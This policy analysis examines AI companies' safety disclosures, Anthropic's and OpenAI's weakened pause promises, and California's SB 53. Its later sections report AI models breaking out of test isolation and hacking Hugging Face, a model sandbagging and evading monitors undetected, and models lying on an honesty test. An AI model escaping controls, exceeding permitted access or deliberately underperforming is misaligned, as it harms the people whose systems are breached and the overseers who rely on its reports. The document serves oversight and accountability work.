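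All of these changes affect what companies publish. They could also affect what companies do, since an employee who has to publicly report a test has a reason to run it, and outside experts who read the method may spot a mistake. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index helps make companies more transparent, but it did not measure whether they ran better tests or delayed dangerous models.

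The argument that companies choose what to disclose rests on what they leave out. Wan and colleagues found that three times as many companies published test results on their models' abilities as on their risks. Results on abilities help to sell a model, while results on risks can help someone sue. In the 2025 index, Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence about proprietary information. Google gave more specific reasons, including that details of its computing could help competitors and attackers. Some of these reasons are sound, but IBM disclosed enough to score 95 points, so commercial pressure does not force every company to be secretive.

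The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, an index can stop the worst secrecy but will do little to improve reports that are already average.

The Future of Life Institute gave eight of the nine companies a higher grade for sharing information than for assessing risks, and gave Meta the same grade for both. These grades are a rough way to compare disclosure with testing.

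| Company | Sharing information | Assessing risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |

Companies that share more also tend to test better. But the experts relied largely on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a company that tested well in secret would get poor grades for both testing and disclosure. The information grade also covers matters such as signing codes of conduct. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a company can disclose well and still do mediocre testing than that disclosure causes better testing.

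For now, outsiders can learn more from a missing or very thin safety report than from a long one. A missing or thin report shows that the company has not given the public the evidence it promised, but outsiders reading a long report still can't tell which results the company left out. Someone with access to all the tests could settle this by confirming in the report how many the company ran and how many it reported.

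## AI companies' promises to pause development and to fund safety research

Publishing a safety report does not oblige a company to act on the dangers it describes. In 2023 and 2024, several AI companies went further and promised to stop developing or releasing a model if it reached a stated level of danger before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic, which made the promise first, has since withdrawn most of it. OpenAI also promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research, but outsiders have had no way to check whether it kept that promise.

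### How a promise to pause works

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the US rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level pairs a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards they require. The policy covers catastrophes in which a model directly causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or show early signs of being able to copy itself.

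Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a test gave a warning and the next level's security was not ready, the company would pause training and analyse the risk. It could resume if the test had been too cautious, but otherwise it had to finish the safeguards first. If the model had already passed the danger level, staff would lock away its weights and consider deleting them.

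Anthropic's tests were supposed to give warning with a sixfold margin in effective compute. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should start to give warnings at 100. A model that passes at 99 units must be tested again by 396, four times as much, which leaves time to stop before 600. But this only works if the company can measure the margin. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic (2026)), Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin and that current methods could not predict it with confidence.

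Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed one exception to the pause, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. Otherwise the company was willing to act alone. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic described the pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

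OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon made similar promises. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated a model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It would release only models rated medium or below, and would continue developing only those rated high or below. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, gave the company more discretion. If a model reached a warning level too soon, the company would pause release or development or take other measures, such as running more precise tests.

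Later that month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Because each company sets its own thresholds, it can make a pause very unlikely by setting them high.

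The deadline for publishing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to check, and at least two signatories missed it. xAI's February 2025 draft was mostly placeholders, and the company did not publish a fuller version until August. Gallagher reports this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies. Future of Life Institute researchers found that Mistral still had no public framework of its own in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

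### Comparing the versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic keeps every version of its policy online, so anyone can compare them. The table compares wording from the 2023 policy and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the main change, with wording from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. "ASL" stands for AI Safety Level. "RAND SL4" is a security standard meant to stop state hackers from stealing a model.

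| Subject | Earlier wording | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping until safeguards are ready | 2023: "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | On its safety recommendations for the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Removed as a general promise; made conditional on rivals for the most capable models |
| Preparing for a pause | 2023: "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" | No equivalent | Removed |
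| Security for models that greatly speed up AI research | 2025: "At minimum, the ASL-4 Security Standard" | "security roughly in line with RAND SL4", as a recommendation to the industry | Made conditional on rivals |
| Rules for more dangerous future models | 2023: "commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" | A developer "should make a strong argument" that its models are safe | Made vaguer |
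| First threshold for automating AI research | 2025: "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Lower threshold removed |
| Reporting on risk | 2025: summaries of test and safeguard reports with each release | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Made stricter |

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay a model are in an appendix, and both depend on what other companies do. They cover only "highly capable" models, currently those that meet the new threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

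These conditions leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model without adequate safeguards while two rivals are close behind, one careful and one careless. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because one rival is careless. So Anthropic has not promised to delay in any close race that includes a careless competitor, which is probably the most likely kind. It still promises to keep its existing level 3 protections whatever its rivals do.

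The retreat began well before 2026. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that other companies' models posing a risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". A footnote in the second version, a year later, had nearly the opposite effect. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", though it would also say so publicly and press the US government to regulate. An auditor who read only the main text in 2025 would have thought the promise was unconditional.

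Anthropic also loosened smaller rules around the time they became inconvenient. In 2024 it ran one round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

The change to the research threshold deserves the most suspicion. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Under the old policy, if a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Two weeks after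 the announcement, Anthropic removed the threshold. In its defence, it had already published a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work, although the policy did not yet require one.

Later versions have not restored the promise to pause. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but every company has that freedom without a policy. Another April change was a real improvement because it let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy, request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still contains the sentence about not committing unilaterally.

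### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' replies

Anthropic's main stated reason for withdrawing the promise is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company withdrew the promise before it had ever required a pause.

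When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. More powerful models become available before longer laboratory studies finish. The company also cited slow government action and a RAND report's assessment that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

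Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, as saying that the old one also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could force a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But the problem is serious for an auditor, because a company that judges its own models can avoid a pause without breaking any rule by deciding that a model falls just short of the threshold.

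Dropping the promise to pause reduces the pressure on Anthropic to understate risks and may make its risk reports more candid. It also lets Anthropic report a high risk and release the model anyway. Letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold would have dealt with the same conflict of interest without dropping the promise.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause development, but became more positive. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that the company had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for careless rivals, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest policy is better than one the company would not follow. They also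 welcome the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

Williams and Freund's objections are still substantial. A company that has promised to pause damages its reputation if it releases a dangerous model, and a pause would have signalled to governments that the danger was serious. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models. Both would cost little, and an outsider with access to payroll or board records could check them.

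Anthropic has replaced firm rules with a published "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, and it grades its own progress. By April it had met two goals, launching research projects on unusually strong security and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. These are only activities, and starting a project is an easy goal to meet. The old rules achieved more, by Anthropic's own account, because having to comply with them drove it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is good evidence that a binding promise can change a company's behaviour even if it never leads to a pause.

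According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Strictly speaking, it probably did not, because the policy always allowed the board to approve changes, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic refused to pause when a model required it. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it should hold even when pausing would hurt the company. If a company can withdraw the promise as a pause becomes likely, the public should give it little weight.

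It is unclear whether Anthropic's 2026 policy is consistent with the Seoul commitments. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that its policy helped satisfy them, and they make no exception for companies whose rivals are careless. The 2026 policy allows Anthropic to proceed when the risk from AI across the industry is high, if it can justify its own contribution and its board and trust approve. Anthropic could argue that it has not crossed any threshold it considers intolerable, but it would then have to say where that threshold now is.

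### Pause promises at other companies

In April 2025, OpenAI made its promise conditional on what its rivals do. The second version of its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar exception.

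The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index has thinner evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta. Its headline finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or voided promises to pause. In the detailed section, the points about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta come from a single reviewer, who thought Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier promise and Meta had backslid. The reviewer may well be right, but an audit should set the old and new wording side by side, and the section does not.

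In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or stop the most advanced AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three would require other leading companies, including those in China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None promised to pause first, and the proposals do not define what would start or end a pause, so auditors have nothing to check yet.

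xAI shows what can happen to a promise that is easy to check. Its August 2025 framework set a numerical limit: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. That is a weak excuse, since a coding model that acts on its own may do more damage by lying than a chatbot would. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit. This could reflect real improvement or training aimed at the test, and the score alone cannot show which.

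A pause also depends on testing the right model. In February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini, that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new safety tests after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these tests, Google first replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier tests applied, and later said it had done additional tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The timing supports this but does not prove it. Google could resolve the question by publishing the date and model version of each test.

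### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The index is the best-known attempt to compare companies using such evidence. Its summer edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and "existential safety", which means preparation for AI that could escape human control. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven volunteer reviewers.

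Each reviewer reads the evidence in the areas that match their expertise and gives every company one letter grade per area, weighing the indicators as they see fit rather than scoring them one by one. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades for each area, then averages the six area scores.

Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The table is probably right, because scores seem to be rounded down to the nearest grade. Anthropic, for example, got a C+ although its score was only 0.04 below the 2.7 needed for a B-.

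The six areas count equally, and no company earned more than a D+ for existential safety. Without that area, Anthropic's average would be about 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI's about 2.4, a C+. Preparing for the most extreme risks may well deserve a sixth of the grade or more, but someone who cares mainly about present harms would grade the companies higher on the same evidence.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. A company graded B, C and D gets the same average as one with three Cs. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a reason for every point in their White House scoring. But expert panels can make better use of evidence that doesn't fit a yes-or-no question. For example, the reviewers could criticise Anthropic's retreat and still give its framework a B-, the highest grade in that area, because it remained the most detailed.

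The institute also campaigns, aiming to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that they were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Stuart Russell, said on the institute's website that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than Anthropic's policy, which lets the company proceed despite high risk but does not say that it plans to.

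Two of the indicators reward cooperation with the institute. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. These are two of ten indicators in one area, information sharing, so they probably had little effect on the overall grades. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. That objection may excuse the lack of some safeguards, but it does not excuse the lack of a framework.

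The index is more reliable for the evidence it collects than for its exact grades. Readers can easily confirm its claim about Anthropic's pause by reading the policies, whatever the reviewers think about AI.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. It created a "Superalignment" team for the work, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The promise looks unusually easy to audit because it gives an amount and a period, though companies normally keep information about their resources private.

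OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that it had never come close to receiving 20%. Most of these sources were anonymous, and people who leave a company after a dispute may describe it harshly. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, so OpenAI probably gave the team much less than outsiders had expected.

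It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the promise, because the promise set no yearly schedule. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and owed 20 of them by July 2027. It could provide five units a year, or one unit a year for three years and 17 in the fourth. A team that had received one unit by May 2024 would be far behind under the first schedule but on time under the second.

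The total was also unclear, because OpenAI did not publish it and "secured" could include chips the company had ordered but not yet received. The words "to date" meant the promise would not grow with the company. If OpenAI's computing power later rose from 100 units to 1,000, the promised 20 units would be only 2% of the new total.

OpenAI did not define which work would count toward its promise. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, so a company could count much of its ordinary product development as alignment research. After disbanding the team, OpenAI could also count work by other teams. To check the promise, an auditor would need the total computing OpenAI had on the day of the announcement, a list of qualifying projects and a record of the computing each one used. A yearly minimum would have let the auditor judge progress before 2027.

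### What a delayed release can prove

Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model in 2026 shows that a company may hold back a product it considers dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them without human guidance. Anthropic judged it too consequential to release without strong restrictions, and the public did not get a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, until June.

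Anthropic held the model back even though it had competitors. That is better evidence than any policy text that concern about danger can affect a release.

But the delay does not show that Anthropic would pause in a harder case. It restricted one model, a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development, and it soon had a successor to sell. It may also have had commercial reasons for the delay, since it could lose customers if its model helped criminals break into their systems. A tougher test would be a danger that no available safeguard could reduce, at a time when rivals were releasing similar models.

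A single delay also doesn't show how strict a company's standard is. Suppose a company shelves a model after poor results in safety tests and releases a replacement a few months later. It may have rejected the only model that failed, or it may have released others that came close to failing. The most useful evidence would be both models' scores and the pass mark, with proof that the company set the pass mark before the tests. If the replacement passed the same tests by a clear margin, the standard probably improved the product. The delay would be much weaker evidence of this if the company changed the tests or the pass mark in between.

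## California's SB 53 and the complaints against OpenAI

An AI company that ignored its own safety framework used to risk little more than bad publicity. California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53. Since January 2026, the act has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company still writes its own framework, but the state can now seek a penalty if the company violates it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of violating its own framework.

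### What the law requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot conversation that encourages self-harm would not count.

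A large developer has five main duties:

- Framework: publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testers and risks from internal use. The company must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.
- Transparency report: publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments the company made under its framework, their results, and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as this report.
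- Internal use: regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models.
- Incidents: report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
- Honesty: make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks or about compliance with the framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

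The law sets almost no minimum for what a framework must promise. A California Assembly committee noted in its analysis of the bill that developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Each company sets its own danger thresholds, as under the Seoul commitments.

SB 53 bars companies from punishing employees who report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their managers, but it protects only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a broken promise would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. The narrower coverage is a loss for auditors, who need insiders' testimony.

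The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Before passing the bill, lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the attorney general write detailed rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two laws with an Illinois law that also requires independent audits.

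### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

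Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's defence in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

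Several outsiders who read the framework disagreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that two other analysts reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's timing also counts against it, because the company explained its interpretation in the safety report published with the model, and outsiders learned of the extra condition only when OpenAI relied on it. A duty to follow a framework does little to constrain a company that can resolve each ambiguity in its own favour when it releases a model.

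OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the High rating anyway. It also lacked definitive evidence about long-range autonomy, yet it assumed that the model did not have it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That was a good reason to be as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

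The complaint is persuasive but is not proof, because outsiders could not see which safeguards were running at launch. The attorney general's office could have demanded that information. It told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designated as its framework under the California law. In September the Midas Project accused the company of failing to follow it, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) describe in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had promised to give every new model a risk tier, from one to three, in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But the system cards for GPT-5.6,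 its earlier preview and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

Anyone can check this accusation, because both the framework and the cards are public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* promises less than the complaint suggests. It defines tiers for three of the four categories but not for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers for each category before it accepts a model's remaining risk.

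In its framework, OpenAI promises to document the results of its assessments in a model report and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere. The framework commits OpenAI to using tiers internally in most cases, but not to telling the public which tier a model is in.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a different scale, rating the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. None of the six entries OpenAI made in the card's change log between 9 and 29 September adds a tier.

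The omission hardly matters for cybersecurity, because readers can infer the answer. OpenAI says that Astra, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The new framework defines Tier 3 almost exactly this way.

Loss of control is harder to judge. A Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on complex tasks and can "reliably" evade detection, including by software that monitors its written reasoning. OpenAI reports that in adversarial tests Astra deliberately underperformed without being detected, and that it could "sometimes" evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI considered this reliable enough for Tier 2, and they most need to know in this category because of what OpenAI's models had done in July.

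OpenAI published a good deal of evidence on loss of control but not its conclusion about the tier. The contents list of the Astra card shows long sections on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model, with outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) had used nearly the same words when it announced the new framework in May, so it did not invent this explanation in response to the complaint. But the reply does not address the main issue, which is that OpenAI itself chose the newer document as the one it must legally follow.

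The best argument for the complaint is that the law requires a transparency report to summarise the results of the assessments a company made under its framework. If OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control, the tier looks like one of those results, and the company should have published it. If OpenAI assigned none, it would have to explain why assigning one was not "appropriate and practicable". OpenAI could answer that the law requires only a summary, or point to another published report that gives the tier. A court would need the company's internal records to decide, and the complaint alone does not establish a violation.

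OpenAI has been slow to change its format. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published two months after the complaint, still follows the Preparedness Framework's categories in its risk assessment.

### Why the law did not cover the July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced to show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

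SB 53 requires companies to plan for catastrophic risks, including autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control. Yet the state said this incident did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The reason is how the law defines a critical safety incident.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | How the July incident compares |
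|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | Reported harm far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

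Only the last row might have applied. OpenAI had designed the tests to measure hacking, not to see whether models would escape its controls, so the exception for tests may not cover what happened. But breaking through a barrier does not necessarily mean deceiving the company that built it. To decide whether the incident counted, an official would need detailed logs of what the models did, and OpenAI had no duty to send logs unless the incident already counted.

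New York's shorter deadline would not fix this problem, because it applies only to incidents that a company has to report. A better rule would require companies to report any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, whatever the damage. Officials could then learn from small failures before a large one happens.

Other officials did respond in August, when state attorneys general warned OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. The letter cites press reports that OpenAI had found monitoring systems disconnected during earlier tests. Fortune (2026) reported that experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly set up its safeguards against misalignment, which were the subject of the February complaint.

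Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that settling for a narrower law had been a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Newsom ordered state agencies in September to prepare recommendations by 16 November on wider incident reporting and mandatory independent checks.

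OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may be sincere, since the company had paused some internal work on Astra until it could add stronger security. It may also suit OpenAI commercially. Fortune noted that such safeguards can be expensive, and a company that has already paid for them benefits if its rivals must pay too.

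### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure and closely monitored conditions.

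Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and the count does not measure how serious each incident was. But if it is roughly right, the public had heard of only a small share of the failures that a broader reporting law might have revealed.

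Private groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, so they have also had to look for another route. Four organisations, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in November. In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund asks for a court order against the companies under the same unfair competition law that Bonta used.

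### What the state can verify

According to *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, SB 53 trusts AI companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify what the companies say. Singer and colleagues see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for better policies later, since acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected.

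So far the state has limited means of verifying what companies report. Officials can easily check whether a company has published a framework, justified a change on time and issued a report with each model. They can also read the confidential summaries of risks from internal use. But SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections or require companies to let anyone rerun their tests. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that several bodies share the work because there is no dedicated regulator. The emergency office reviews incidents, the technology department suggests new definitions and the attorney general sues companies that violate the law.

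Both of the Midas Project's complaints depend on simple facts that someone with access could establish quickly: which safeguards were running when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and which tier, if any, OpenAI gave Astra. The attorney general can subpoena this information, but Bonta's experience suggests that a company can slow the process.

The public will learn even less, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the emergency office will publish only anonymized, combined information about them each year. Outsiders will not be able to tell which company had an incident or whether it reported one.

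Singer and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Several people who worked on the report have since joined organisations with an interest in the outcome. One writer went to Anthropic, another to the emergency office, and an adviser to OpenAI.

The penalties are also small. If a court treated every missing tier as a separate violation, there would be three in each of the three system cards, because OpenAI defined tiers in three categories. The maximum penalty for all nine would be $9 million. Gallagher gives OpenAI's valuation as $730 billion, about 80,000 times as much. A public finding that OpenAI had broken the law might hurt the company more than the penalty.

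### Do companies promise less when promises are binding?

SB 53 gives companies a reason to be vague, because it penalises them for breaking precise promises but not for making vague ones. OpenAI and Anthropic each now have a voluntary policy and a separate framework for legal compliance. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published its compliance framework just before the law took effect, although it had endorsed the bill.

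| Subject | Voluntary policy | Framework for SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: rating danger | 2023: rates each model low, medium, high or critical | 2026: uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" |
| OpenAI: acting on the rating | 2023: releases only models rated medium or below, and continues developing only those rated high or below | 2026: applies "appropriate safety mitigations" and does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
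| OpenAI: risks covered | 2026: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | 2026: also nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and wider loss of control |
| Anthropic: acting on the rating | 2025: requires specific safeguards at each safety level | Defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards, according to Gallagher |

The legal framework is looser in three of the four rows. OpenAI's legal framework covers more kinds of risk, which is a gain, but it does not tie specific safeguards to any tier. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because the Preparedness Framework called for specific safeguards at a specific rating. A similar complaint would be harder to make under the new framework.

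The comparison suggests that companies keep their most specific promises out of the document they can be penalised for breaking. It does not show that SB 53 caused them to weaken their voluntary promises. OpenAI had already made its framework conditional on rivals before the law passed, and it wrote its new framework partly to meet a European code of practice. Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping its promise to pause.

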